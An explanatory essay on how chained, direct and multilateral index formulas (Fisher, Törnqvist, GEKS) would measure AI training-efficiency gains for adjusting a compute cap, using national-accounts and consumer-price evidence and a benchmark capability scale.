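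BEA had dealt with the problem by moving the base year forward about every five years, which lowered the growth it had already reported. In *Chain-weighting*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Steindel notes that the move from 1982 to 1987 prices cut measured average growth for 1982 to 1988 by 0.3 percentage points a year. He compares this to some economists' estimate that the decline in American saving had reduced growth by about half a percentage point a year in the 1980s.

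Steindel illustrates chaining with an imaginary economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, its output of chips rises by 30 per cent. Its output of computers rises eightfold, while their price falls from $10,000 to $1,250. Total output grows by 253 per cent at 1977 prices and by 53 per cent at 1992 prices. Chaining averages the growth rates at the starting and ending prices of each five-year period, then links the periods, which gives total growth of 108 per cent.

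Landefeld and Parker announced in BEA's official account, *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* (1995), that BEA would switch to yearly Fisher links. They explain that fixed weights had overstated growth after the base year and understated it before. In one then-recent quarter, the fixed-weight measure showed the economy growing while the chained measure showed it shrinking. They expected the change to improve comparisons between expansions, since the old method could overstate growth in the current expansion relative to past ones by as much as one percentage point a year.

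The difference soon became much larger. Whelan reports that BEA's unpublished fixed-weight estimate of GDP growth in 1998, at 1992 prices, was 6.6 per cent. Chained GDP grew by an average of 3.8 per cent a year from 1996 to 1998.

GDP is an index of quantities, and using old prices overstates its growth by giving too much weight to the goods that are growing fastest. For a compute cap, the bias would run the other way. If developers later move their compute to the targets that are improving fastest, using old shares of FLOP would give those targets too little weight and understate the efficiency gain.

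With chaining, BEA also no longer had to revise past growth rates whenever it changed the base year. Steindel points out that a year's growth rate becomes final once BEA has complete data for that year and the one before it. This would suit a cap, because developers could rely on past links. But the newest Fisher link would still be provisional until the regulator had the current year's shares.

With chaining, the parts of real GDP no longer added up to the whole. At fixed prices, consumption, investment, government spending and net exports sum exactly to real GDP. A chained total accumulates growth rates, each calculated with its own year's weights, so there is no single set of prices at which the parts could sum to it. Economists who added and subtracted the parts anyway got wrong answers. Whelan shows that subtracting computer output from chained GDP leaves growth of only 2.1 per cent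 a year for the rest of the economy over 1996 to 1998, which is too low. Computers had become much cheaper since the base year, so extra computers added far less to chained GDP than the subtraction removed.

The loss caused what Oulton calls "a great fuss" in the United States. He adds that European countries had long updated their weights about every five years, and their figures had not added up across those changes either. Steindel expected the loss to matter little in practice, since statisticians could still calculate how much each industry contributed to growth.

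A regulator would face the same difficulty if a developer asked which targets had caused the cap to fall. The Törnqvist index makes this question easier to answer because its logarithm is a sum of separate terms, one for each target. In the ten-year example, A contributes 5 of the 15 doublings, a factor of 32, and B contributes the other 10, a factor of 1,024. The two factors multiply to 32,768.

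### One target and no weights

Chaining does no harm in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to the competition's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, the organisers chose 3.28 to match researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

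*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists a baseline of 45 minutes and the next three records as 31.4, 24.9 and 22.3 minutes. The gains from record to record are factors of 1.43, 1.26 and 1.12. Their product is 2.02, the same as 45 divided by 22.3, because the intermediate times cancel out. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, which brought the total gain to a factor of about 35, regardless of the number or size of the steps in between. Even a mistaken intermediate time would leave the total unchanged if both neighbouring links used it.

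The speedrun has only one target, so it has no shares to update and requires no choice between Laspeyres and Paasche. But its total gain can still be a poor measure of training efficiency in FLOP, because some changes can save time without removing any arithmetic. One record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes when the contestants upgraded PyTorch, the software library they were using. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut another record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code, partly so that the chips loaded data from memory more efficiently. A regulator who applied the speedrun's gains to a FLOP cap would have to exclude the gains from such changes.

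Multiplying the links gives a meaningful total only if the target stays the same. Suppose the organisers had lowered the target loss after the tenth record, which took 7.8 minutes and brought the total gain to 5.8, and the next improvement made training three times faster at the new target but would have made it only twice as fast at the old one. The chained gain would be 17.3. The true gain at the old target would be 11.5, and finding the total gain at the new target would require running the original code until it reached the lower loss. Changing the model's size could have the same effect, since some methods help large models more than small ones.

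A treaty could avoid this by never changing its target, but targets become obsolete, and a regulator will almost certainly have to replace them over ten years.

### The dispute over chaining

The 2004 edition of the *Consumer Price Index Manual*, an international handbook for statistical offices, advised statisticians to find the goods on sale in both of two neighbouring months and calculate a chained Fisher, Törnqvist or Walsh index, according to the later chapter *Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indices*. (The Walsh index prices an average of the two months' baskets.) The economist Peter Hill had recommended chained indices for prices and quantities that move fairly steadily in one direction, but warned against chaining when they fluctuate, as with seasonal goods and sales. The usual rule is to chain if neighbouring periods resemble each other more than distant ones do.

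Compute requirements should seldom rise, because developers do not forget how to train efficiently. Each target's share of FLOP is less predictable. If compute moves to one target for a year and then back, the chained and direct indices may differ, a gap called chain drift.

Peter von der Lippe (2015), in *Bortkiewicz on Chain Indices and Irving Fisher's Reversal Tests*, rejects chaining on grounds that go back to Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz in the 1920s. Bortkiewicz objected that a chained index has no constant standard of measurement. With a fixed basket, the figures for any two years refer to the same goods, but in a chained index the weights change along with the prices, so changes in the weights can also move the index. He gave an example in which two goods cost 2 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 6 and 3. Both prices triple from the first period to the last, and the direct Laspeyres, Paasche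 and Fisher indices all equal 3, but with his quantities the chained Fisher index is only 2.2.

In *A Critique of International Recommendations Concerning Price Index Formulas*, von der Lippe (1999) argued that the international guidelines give up pure price comparison for formulas that are hard to interpret.

Supporters of chaining reply that a fixed basket is of little use once it contains things that nobody buys. Whelan questions the value of knowing how output would have grown if prices had stayed at their level in some arbitrary year, especially when the growth would not have happened without the fall in prices. Irving Fisher thought that comparing two recent years through a distant base was like measuring two men's heights from the floor when they could stand back to back.

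Bortkiewicz's example also applies poorly to AI training, because it depends on one price halving and then rising sixfold. A compute requirement could change that way only if the regulator had measured it badly.

Bortkiewicz's objection to path dependence is harder to dismiss. A chained index depends on everything that happened between the first year and the last, which he called a foreign element in the comparison. Changing only the shares in years 1 to 9 of the ten-year example shows how large the effect might be. If developers leave B's share at 10 per cent through year 9 and raise it to 90 per cent in year 10, the chained Törnqvist gain is 2,702. If they raise it to 90 per cent in year 1 and keep it there, the gain is 397,336. The cap in the first case is 147 times the cap in the second, although the training methods at the end are identical. The direct Törnqvist gain is 32,768 in both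 cases.

This is defensible for GDP, because economists want to know how fast the economy grew in each year, and progress in computers should count for more in years when people spend more on computers. It is harder to defend for a cap, which is meant to compare what a run can achieve today with what it could achieve at the start. That comparison does not depend on which runs developers made in year 4. Developers would also still have a reason to delay runs at fast-improving targets, and each year of delay would permanently raise the cap.

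Bortkiewicz noticed a similar problem when prices in two countries are compared by way of a third, since the answer can depend on which country is in the middle. Unlike years, models from rival developers have no natural order. A chain that runs through one company's intermediate model could give a different gain from one that runs through another's, so a treaty would have to specify which models to link.

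Marshall's contemporary Francis Edgeworth thought that many arguments about averages were between people "literally at cross purposes" (quoted in Diewert 2020, *Basic Index Number Theory*). That is partly true here. A regulator may need to measure gains in short steps, but this does not require new weights each year. A geometric mean with fixed weights avoids path dependence. With half the weight on each target in the ten-year example, the gain is 32,768 however developers allocate their compute. Path dependence returns only when the regulator adds or removes a target, since the weights then have to change.

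## Chain drift and how it is tested

A chained index can show a gain in efficiency even when every compute requirement has returned to its starting level. In this invented example, developers have access to a large collection of computer code for one year. While they have it, they need only half as much compute to reach target A, a score in programming, so they make three runs at A instead of one. They lose access the next year, but last year's models still work, so they make only half as many runs as usual. The year after that, everything is back to normal. Target B always needs 100 units of compute, and developers always make one run at it. (The runs could be in hundreds.)

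| Year | Requirement, A | Requirement, B | Runs at A | Runs at B | Fisher link | Chained Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.949 |

Year 3 is identical to year 0, but the chained requirement index is 0.949, which is a false gain of about 5 per cent. If the same cycle repeated ten times, the false gain would compound to a factor of 1.69. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 5.9 × 10^23 without any progress in training methods.

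The drift arises because A has more weight when its requirement falls than when it rises. Target A takes 50 per cent of all FLOP in year 0, 60 per cent in year 1 and 33 per cent in year 2, so its average share is 55 per cent over the fall and 47 per cent over the rise. The number of runs at A returns to normal only in the last link, when no requirement changes. The Fisher index satisfies the identity test, which requires an index of 1 when no requirement changes, so the last link cannot undo the error. If developers had returned to one run at A in year 2, the second link would have exactly reversed the first, and there would be no drift.

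### The circularity and unity tests

The circularity test checks for transitivity by comparing the chained index with the direct one. If *P*(0,1) is the requirement index from year 0 to year 1, the drift over *T* years is

drift = *P*(0,1) × *P*(1,2) × … × *P*(*T*−1,*T*) ÷ *P*(0,*T*)

A transitive formula always gives 1. A result below 1 means the chained index has fallen further than the direct one. If the direct index is right, the regulator has overstated the efficiency gain and cut the cap too far. In the example, the direct index is 1 and the drift is 0.949.

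Real data never return exactly to their starting point, so C. M. Walsh proposed in 1901 to make them do so artificially. His unity test, also known as the multiperiod identity test, adds an imaginary last period with the prices and quantities of the first. The product of all the links should then be 1:

*P*(0,1) × *P*(1,2) × … × *P*(*T*−1,*T*) × *P*(*T*,0) = 1

If a formula passes the time reversal test, as Fisher and Törnqvist do, the closing link from the last period back to the first is the reciprocal of the direct index. The unity test then gives the same figure as comparing the chain with the direct index. The two tests can differ for Laspeyres. For example, a Laspeyres chain with a single link equals the direct index but can still fail the unity test.

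Neither test shows which index is wrong when the chained and direct figures disagree. Gregory Kurtzon (2025) points out in *Combining Hedonic with Multilateral Indexes for Turnover and Chain Drift* that the closing link spans a much longer time than the others. Prices differ more between its two ends, and fewer goods are on sale at both, so it is the least reliable link.

This can make the tests badly misleading when training progress is uneven. In the ten-year example where target B's share of compute rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the chained Fisher index is closer to the Divisia figure than the direct index is. Yet the circularity test gives a drift of 2.8, which suggests that the chained index has fallen far too little. A regulator who relied on the test would therefore discard the better index.

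### Substitution and artefact

Kurtzon, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), had earlier separated the intended effects of chaining from the accidental ones. *How Much Does Formula vs. Chaining Matter for a Cost-of-Living Index?* (Kurtzon, 2017) compared the main American consumer price index, which at the time kept the same quantities for about three years on average, with the chained version, which updates them every month. The chained index rose more slowly between 2000 and 2009. Depending on the order in which he changed the weights and the formula, 86 to 96 per cent of the gap came from letting quantities change, which took into account that shoppers had moved away from goods that became relatively expensive.

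Updating the weights can also produce drift unrelated to lasting substitution. Kurtzon recalculated the main index with monthly weights but kept the Laspeyres formula. The result ended about as far above the main index as the chained index was below it, because prices that swung from month to month had become correlated with the weights. Substitution alone should have moved the result down towards the chained index.

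To remove this drift, Kurtzon replaced each category's monthly price changes with its average monthly change over the whole period. Every category still ended at the correct price, but no price swings remained that could correlate with the weights. A Laspeyres index with monthly links then came close to the official chained index. He concluded that without drift, the choice of formula matters little for monthly links, because prices change so little in a month. That conclusion would not apply to yearly links when compute requirements halve or fall by three quarters in a year.

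### Prices that bounce

The statistician Bohdan Szulc used the word "bounce" in 1983 for prices that go up and down without a lasting change. Kurtzon gives an example with two goods that each take half of spending. Their prices alternate between 1 and 2, one rising as the other falls. There is no inflation in the long run, but the Laspeyres link is the average of 2 and ½, so the chained index rises by 25 per cent every period. After ten periods it is more than nine times its correct level. A chained Paasche index falls by 20 per cent every period. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, so it stays at 1.

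Fisher and Törnqvist therefore withstand bounce as long as quantities respond to prices at once and in the same way in both directions. But supermarket customers stock up on detergent during a sale, then buy less than usual when the price goes back up. The price cut gets a large weight and the later rise a small one, so the index drifts downwards. Kurtzon (2025) applied the unity test to American grocery and drugstore sales from 2001 to 2012. Monthly chained Törnqvist indices drifted down in all 14 categories he examined, from yogurt to razors.

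Other shoppers react late, perhaps because they have to find out about an alternative or are used to a brand. Von Auer (2024) explains in *Inflation Measurement in the Presence of Stockpiling and Smoothing of Consumption* that the drift then goes the other way. When the price of a good falls, sales do not respond yet, so the fall has a small weight. Sales then grow while the price is steady, which has no effect on the index. By the time the price goes back up, sales are high, so the increase has a large weight.

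The same thing could happen with compute if developers plan their runs a year ahead. Suppose the requirement for A is 100, 50, 50, 100 and 100 units over five years, but the number of runs at A changes a year late and is 1, 1, 3, 3 and 1. With B unchanged, the chained Fisher index ends at 1.2, so the cap would rise by a fifth even though the requirements end where they started.

These opposite effects explain why two older studies of shop data, both using weekly chained Törnqvist indices, found upward drift for canned tuna and downward drift for detergents. The tuna study found that buyers responded weakly when a sale began and strongly once the shop advertised it, which is the delayed pattern.

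Von Auer simulated both kinds of household to see how large the drift could become. The households chose among 40 products over 120 periods. Some products went on sale regularly and others changed price at random. All prices eventually returned to their starting levels, so any remaining change in the index was drift. The averages over 5,000 simulations were as follows.

| Formula | All households stockpile | All households react late | One quarter stockpile, the rest react late |
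|---|---|---|---|
| Törnqvist | −8.5% | +9.6% | +4.9% |
| Fisher | −8.0% | +9.1% | +4.7% |

Fisher did slightly better than Törnqvist in every case. It also does slightly better in the code collection example, where the chained Fisher index ends at 0.949 and a chained Törnqvist index would end at 0.944. In *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative Indexes*, however, Ehemann argues from both theory and data that Törnqvist is less prone to drift than Fisher, and adds that the direction of Fisher drift is sometimes predictable.

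The disagreement may come from differences in the data. Törnqvist is clearly safer when requirements follow steady but very different trends, as in the ten-year examples. If requirements fluctuate instead, the difference between the formulas is small compared with the drift itself. Training is more likely to follow the first pattern, which favours Törnqvist.

### The American test, 1999 to 2017

BLS has looked for drift in its chained consumer price index, which has monthly Törnqvist links. Its economists used data from December 1999 to December 2017, when the price survey covered the same 38 areas. They compared chained and direct indices and ran the unity test for every combination of starting and ending month. They also calculated an index that compares all months at once and therefore cannot drift.

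Chaining added 0.11 per cent a year to measured price change compared with that index, or 2.1 per cent over the 18 years. Prices rose by about 40 per cent in the same period, so the error was small but not negligible.

The results of the circularity test depended heavily on the starting month. By December 2017, an index starting in December 1999 had drifted by 5 per cent, while one starting a month later had drifted by only 0.2 per cent in the other direction. People presumably buy an unusual mix of things in December, so that month's basket is a poor one for a comparison across 18 years. When BLS used the whole of 2000 as the base, it found no significant drift. Törnqvist indices with monthly, quarterly and yearly links also ended within 1 per cent of each other. Most of the apparent drift therefore came from the base month rather than from chaining.

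The base year of a compute cap could cause the same problem. If a treaty started in a year when several developers were training programming models, every later circularity test would compare the chain with an unusual basket. Averaging the shares of FLOP over two or three years before the treaty starts would reduce the problem.

The monthly chained Laspeyres index drifted upwards in 99 per cent of the unity tests, by an average of 1 per cent a year. That is a large error in an index that should have risen by less than 2 per cent a year. Updating the weights less often reduced the drift. The Törnqvist index drifted by an average of 0.05 per cent, upwards about as often as downwards.

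BLS also found substantial drift in some of the 70 classes of spending within the index, although most came close to passing the circularity test. Averaging over all household spending seems to dilute the worst cases, but an index of training efficiency with five or ten targets would have much less to average over.

An earlier BLS study, Klick's *Measurement of Chain Drift in the Chained CPI‐U*, found even less drift. Ehemann's *Evaluating and Adjusting for Chain Drift in National Economic Accounts* similarly found that chain drift in the American national accounts does not usually impair the accuracy of the figures but is occasionally large.

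### What could bounce in training

Genuine efficiency gains should seldom reverse, but measured gains are less stable. Test questions may leak into training data, letting models reach a score with less compute than the underlying skill requires. The measured compute requirement then rises again when the test's organisers replace the questions. Later experiments may also overturn an estimate, which reflects statistical error as well as drift.

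A temporary error in a measured requirement is fairly harmless if developers do not change their behaviour. Suppose two targets each take half of all FLOP, and the measured requirement for one of them halves and then recovers. The chained Fisher and Törnqvist indices return to 1, but the chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.125, so each such error would raise the cap by an eighth.

Losing access to data is more serious because it changes what developers do. A court ruling or an expired licence could make a target harder to reach again, and developers who expected this would train as many models as they could beforehand, since trained models are even easier to store than detergent. The code collection example follows this pattern, which lowers the cap too far.

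The mix of runs probably varies most. A few companies account for most large runs, and one of them might concentrate on programming in one year and on video in the next. Such swings would not affect the index if compute requirements stayed the same, and would affect it very little if requirements changed as slowly as consumer prices. But if the requirement for one target halves in a year while the requirement for another falls by three quarters, moving ten percentage points of average share from the slower target to the faster one raises the Törnqvist link by 7 per cent. Over ten years, the errors will partly cancel if these shifts in share are random, but will add up if compute regularly goes wherever progress is fastest.

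### Drift without any reversal

Drift can occur even when requirements never rise. In another invented example, the requirement for target A falls by three quarters in the first year only, and the requirement for target B falls by three quarters in the second year only. Both multipliers are 4 after two years, so the gain is 4 whatever the weights.

Suppose developers concentrate on whichever target is improving, and A's share of FLOP falls from 90 per cent to 50 and then to 10. The improving target then has an average share of 70 per cent in each link, so each Törnqvist link is 4^0.7, or 2.64. The chained Törnqvist gain is 6.96, and the chained Fisher gain is only slightly better at 6.75. A cap of 10^24 FLOP should fall to 2.5 × 10^23, but using the Törnqvist figure would lower it to 1.4 × 10^23.

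If developers instead concentrate on the target that is not improving, so that A's share rises from 10 per cent to 50 and then to 90, the chained Törnqvist gain is only 2.3 and the cap ends at 4.4 × 10^23. This is the path dependence that Bortkiewicz objected to, in a case where the correct answer is clear.

Consumer electronics provide some evidence that drift of this kind can be large. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, studied American retail sales from 2011 to 2020. The price of a television or laptop model mostly falls after it goes on sale. The model's market share rises at first, while its price is above its lifetime average, and declines later, when the price is below that average. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler show algebraically that this combination makes a chained Törnqvist index fall faster than their benchmark,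 a single regression that pools prices from all months.

| Product | Chained Törnqvist, change per year | Benchmark, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −26.9% | −17.5% |
| Notebook computers | −15.7% | −7.6% |
| Desktop computers | −11.6% | −5.7% |
| Tablets | −16.7% | −13.8% |

At these rates, television prices would fall 23-fold over ten years by the chained index and 7-fold by the benchmark. An error of that size would leave a compute cap at less than a third of its proper level. The two indices differed only slightly for calculators and dot matrix printers, whose technology was no longer changing much.

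Training targets could well follow a similar pattern. Developers would take up a target when it first became achievable but still took a lot of compute to reach, put more compute into it for a while, and abandon it once every model exceeded it. If so, the chained index would overstate the efficiency gain.

These results depend on a benchmark that other economists have criticised. *Alternative Basic Heading PPP Aggregation Methods* is more reassuring about chaining. Using data that included technology goods with very large price declines, it found that a chained Törnqvist index stayed very close to a benchmark index that combines direct Törnqvist comparisons between all periods. But Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler object to using that kind of index as a benchmark. Each link in a chain holds quality constant at a different level, so the chain counts some of the improvement in quality as a change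 in price. They argue that the combined index has the same fault, because most of its comparisons also go through a third period. The close agreement may only mean that both indices are wrong by similar amounts.

For a compute cap, bounce is probably a smaller danger than the timing of progress. Large reversals should be uncommon, and Fisher or Törnqvist links deal with the simplest ones. But targets will improve in different years, and developers have good reasons to shift their work toward those that are improving.

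### How often to link

Price bounce distorts a chained Laspeyres index most when the links run from peak to trough and back, as Kurtzon explains. Longer links skip the swings, while much shorter ones make each price change so small that the choice of formula hardly matters. Szulc compared drift to the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which he attributed to resonance.

Shorter links do not reduce chain drift when quantities and prices are out of step. In the code collection example, suppose A's requirement changes at a steady percentage rate within each year and its share of FLOP moves in a straight line. A Törnqvist index with daily links would still end at 0.944, because the weights are higher during the fall than during the rise, however finely the regulator divides the year.

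Longer links help reduce drift. A regulator who skipped year 1 and linked years 0, 2 and 3 would find no change. Von Auer expects less drift from yearly links than from monthly ones because people use up their stocks of beer, or get used to a new product, in weeks or months.

That reassurance is weaker for AI training. A large run takes months to plan and carry out, and a company may use the resulting model for a year or more. If developers shift their compute about once per model generation, yearly links could be close to the worst interval. Links of two or three years would be safer, and with Törnqvist they lose no accuracy as long as trends are smooth. But they would leave the cap out of date for longer, and more targets would become obsolete between links.

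Ehemann notes that different linking intervals give different estimates. A regulator could therefore calculate the index with one-year, two-year and three-year links and investigate any large gap between the results. In the example where A and B improve in turn, yearly links give a gain of 6.96, while a single two-year link gives the correct answer, 4. Kurtzon's averaging method also gives 4, because each target improves by a factor of 2 a year on average, so every link is 2 whatever the shares. However, the method works only for targets that stay in use throughout, and the regulator would have to recalculate the whole chain every year.

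## Comparing all model generations at once

The starting year and the ten years after it make 55 pairs of years. A yearly chain uses the ten pairs of consecutive years, and a direct index uses only the first and last years. A multilateral index uses all 55 pairs and reconciles them, so the gain between any two years is the same whether it is calculated directly or through other years.

Economists first used such indices to compare prices across countries, which have no natural order for chaining. The best known is GEKS. The G stands for Corrado Gini, who pointed out in 1931 that any country or year could serve as the base and that no choice was better justified than the others. He therefore took the geometric mean of the results from all of them. The other letters stand for Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, who derived the same index differently in 1964.

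### The GEKS formula for three generations

Let *G*(*s*,*t*) be the gain from generation *s* to generation *t* according to a two-year formula that passes the time reversal test, such as Fisher or Törnqvist. With *N* generations,

GEKS gain from *s* to *t* = Π[*G*(*s*,*r*) × *G*(*r*,*t*)]^(1/*N*)

where *r* runs over all the generations, including *s* and *t*. Each term in brackets is a route from *s* to *t* by way of *r*.

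In the earlier case where targets A and B improve fourfold in turn and developers concentrate on whichever is improving, the Törnqvist gain is 2.64 for each step and 4 for the direct comparison. The route from generation 0 to generation 2 through generation 1 gives 6.96. The routes through generations 0 and 2 are the same as the direct comparison, so each gives 4. The GEKS gain is the cube root of 4 × 6.96 × 4, which is 4.81.

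| Comparison | Törnqvist gain | GEKS gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 to 1 | 2.64 | 2.19 |
| Generation 1 to 2 | 2.64 | 2.19 |
| Generation 0 to 2 | 4.00 | 4.81 |

The two single-step GEKS gains multiply to 4.81, apart from rounding, so the index is transitive and the circularity test would show no drift. However, the true gain is 4, so the index is still 20 per cent too high. GEKS reduced the error from the chain's 74 per cent by averaging the chain with better comparisons.

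GEKS can even fail the identity test. In the code collection example, a GEKS-Fisher index over all four years is 0.987 in year 2, although every requirement is already back at its starting level. The index returns to exactly 1 in year 3.

Diewert (2021) shows in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* that the GEKS-Törnqvist index equals the direct and chained Törnqvist indices when requirements fall at steady rates and shares change linearly over time.

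The drawback for a cap is that adding a new generation changes the measured gains between older ones. Before generation 2 existed, the gain from generation 0 to generation 1 was 2.64, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have fallen to 3.8 × 10^23. Adding generation 2 lowers that gain to 2.19, which implies that the cap should have been 4.6 × 10^23, although nothing about the two older generations has changed. Diewert's equivalent form of the GEKS-Törnqvist index compares each year with an artificial average year, built from the average shares and average log prices of the whole period. Every new year moves that average, which changes the comparisons between earlier years.

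### Rolling windows and splices

Statistical agencies rarely revise a published consumer price index, so they cannot use GEKS in this pure form. Instead, they calculate it over a fixed-length window. When a new month arrives, they drop the oldest month, recalculate the index over the new window, and attach only the newest figure to the published series. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) added grocery scanner data to its price indices in March 2026 and uses a GEKS-Törnqvist index with a 25-month window.

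Attaching the new figure is called splicing, and it requires a month that both windows contain. A movement splice uses the latest shared month, and a window splice uses the earliest. A mean splice takes the geometric mean over all shared months, which Diewert considers the safest choice because no single unusual month can distort it.

Splicing reintroduces some drift because it chains successive windows together. In the earlier five-year example of developers who react late, the chained Fisher index ends at 1.2 when it should end at 1. GEKS-Fisher over all five years gives exactly 1. With a three-year window, the spliced index ends at 1.06, whichever shared year the regulator uses. With a four-year window, it ends at 1 because the window is long enough to compare years before and after the whole disturbance.

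A regulator with yearly data would have to wait a long time for a large window. A 25-month window of shopping data contains 300 pairs of months, while a five-year window of yearly model generations contains ten pairs.

### Eight years of British shopping

The best evidence on how these methods compare comes from grocery purchases. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) uses a panel of about 30,000 British households a year, who scanned the barcodes of what they brought home between 2012 and 2019. They recorded more than 300 million purchases of food, drink, toiletries and similar goods in 178 categories.

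Products came and went quickly. Only 32 per cent of spending in the last month went on products that the households had also bought in the first month, so a direct comparison of the two months leaves out the other 68 per cent.

| Method | Price change, 2012 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Direct Törnqvist | about +3% |
| Chained Törnqvist, monthly links | −16% |
| GEKS-Törnqvist, all 96 months | +2.5% |

The chained index implausibly showed British groceries becoming 16 per cent cheaper. It did even worse in individual categories, falling by more than 50 per cent in ten and rising by more than 20 per cent in nine. Quarterly links reduced the drift but left much of it. Fox and colleagues also tried linking each month to whichever earlier month had the most similar prices. That was often the month before, so the result was hardly better than an ordinary chain.

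The direct index came close to GEKS overall despite the poor overlap, but it could differ widely from GEKS in categories with high product turnover. The overall agreement should give a regulator little reassurance about AI training, because the goods that disappeared from British shops were mostly replaced by similar ones at similar prices, while a new training target is usually harder than the one it replaces.

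Splicing caused little drift by comparison. With a 25-month window and a mean splice, the median category drifted by a cumulative 1.3 percentage points over the eight years. Year-to-year product turnover was the best predictor of how far a category drifted, while sales promotions and seasonal pricing had no clear effect. Together, these factors explained only about 13 per cent of the differences between categories.

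The choice of formula inside GEKS mattered in a few cases. In one month, the recorded quantities of three flavoured milk drinks changed abruptly, possibly because someone had changed the units of measurement. GEKS-Fisher fell by 43 per cent, but GEKS-Törnqvist fell by only 2.5 per cent because the Törnqvist formula weights products by spending, which had barely changed. This is another reason to prefer Törnqvist for training, where a regulator may know a company's total FLOP better than its number of training runs.

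### Putting benchmarks on one scale

GEKS compares every pair of generations by the compute each needs to reach the same target, but distant generations may have no target in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses a similar gap in test results, which arises because most benchmarks become saturated within a few years. The paper uses models tested on several benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one scale.

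The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.

A hypothetical example shows how this links models that share no test. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0, and both it and a new test have a slope of 1. Model P scores 50 per cent on the old test, so its capability is 0. Model Q scores 88 per cent on the old test, so its capability is 2. Q also scores 50 per cent on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model R takes only the new test and scores 73 per cent, so its capability is 3. R is therefore 3 units above P, but this comparison depends on Q, the only model that took both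 tests.

The real calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To fix the units, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

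### From capability to compute

A second equation relates capability to *F*, the training compute in FLOP:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *b* is the quality of the training methods, and *k* is the capability gained per unit increase in log compute, ln *F*. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, developers can reach the same capability with ln *F* lower by Δ*b*/*k*, so the efficiency multiplier is e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

Separating *k* from *b* is difficult because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same data and algorithms, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, which means ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Using that value, they estimated that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Training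 compute requirements would then be falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain because *k* is in the exponent and differs between families.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain (95% interval) | Cap after one year, from 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 2 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 2.5 × 10^23 |
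| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 5 × 10^22 |

The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9. Estimating *k* from every model with known compute lowers it to between 2.7 and 3.5, though this probably understates the contribution of better algorithms. A single regression of capability on compute and release date gives about 20.

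All these figures come from the same data and nearly the same scale of capability. Fitting the generations together therefore determines the order of the models much better than the size of the gain, and setting a cap requires knowing that size.

### How close it is to a multilateral index

The gain between any two generations depends only on the difference between their values of *b*, so the gains are transitive. They are also estimated jointly, from whatever overlaps exist. The most similar price index method is the time product dummy method, which Diewert describes at length. It treats the logarithm of each price as the sum of a period term, a product term and an error, and fits all the terms at once. Capability corresponds to the period term and difficulty to the product term. If every product is on sale in every period, the unweighted version reduces to the Jevons index.

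*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't use FLOP shares in its formula either. A benchmark counts for more if more models have been tested on it, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. A regulator could still give dangerous skills more weight if enough models have been tested on the relevant benchmarks.

The bigger difference is that the method gives each model only one capability score. A GEKS index starts with a separate multiplier for each target and averages them. The Rosetta method never estimates separate multipliers, so it cannot show that a new training technique cut the compute needed for programming sixfold and for general knowledge twofold. The single score predicts most benchmark results well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. If programming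 is the dangerous skill, the single score would understate progress in it.

### Costs for a compute cap

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it, because the index fits all the data together. On the original scale, a shift of 0.05 units is about a month of progress at the frontier, but with a *k* of 0.168 it changes the estimated compute requirement by 35 per cent. A treaty would therefore need a rule for such revisions.

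The method is also hard to audit. Anyone can rerun the published code, and the fit takes seconds, but every score affects every estimate, so a developer who disputes the result cannot point to one faulty link as they could with a chained index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that the index is hard to interpret because its units do not correspond to anything outside the tests.

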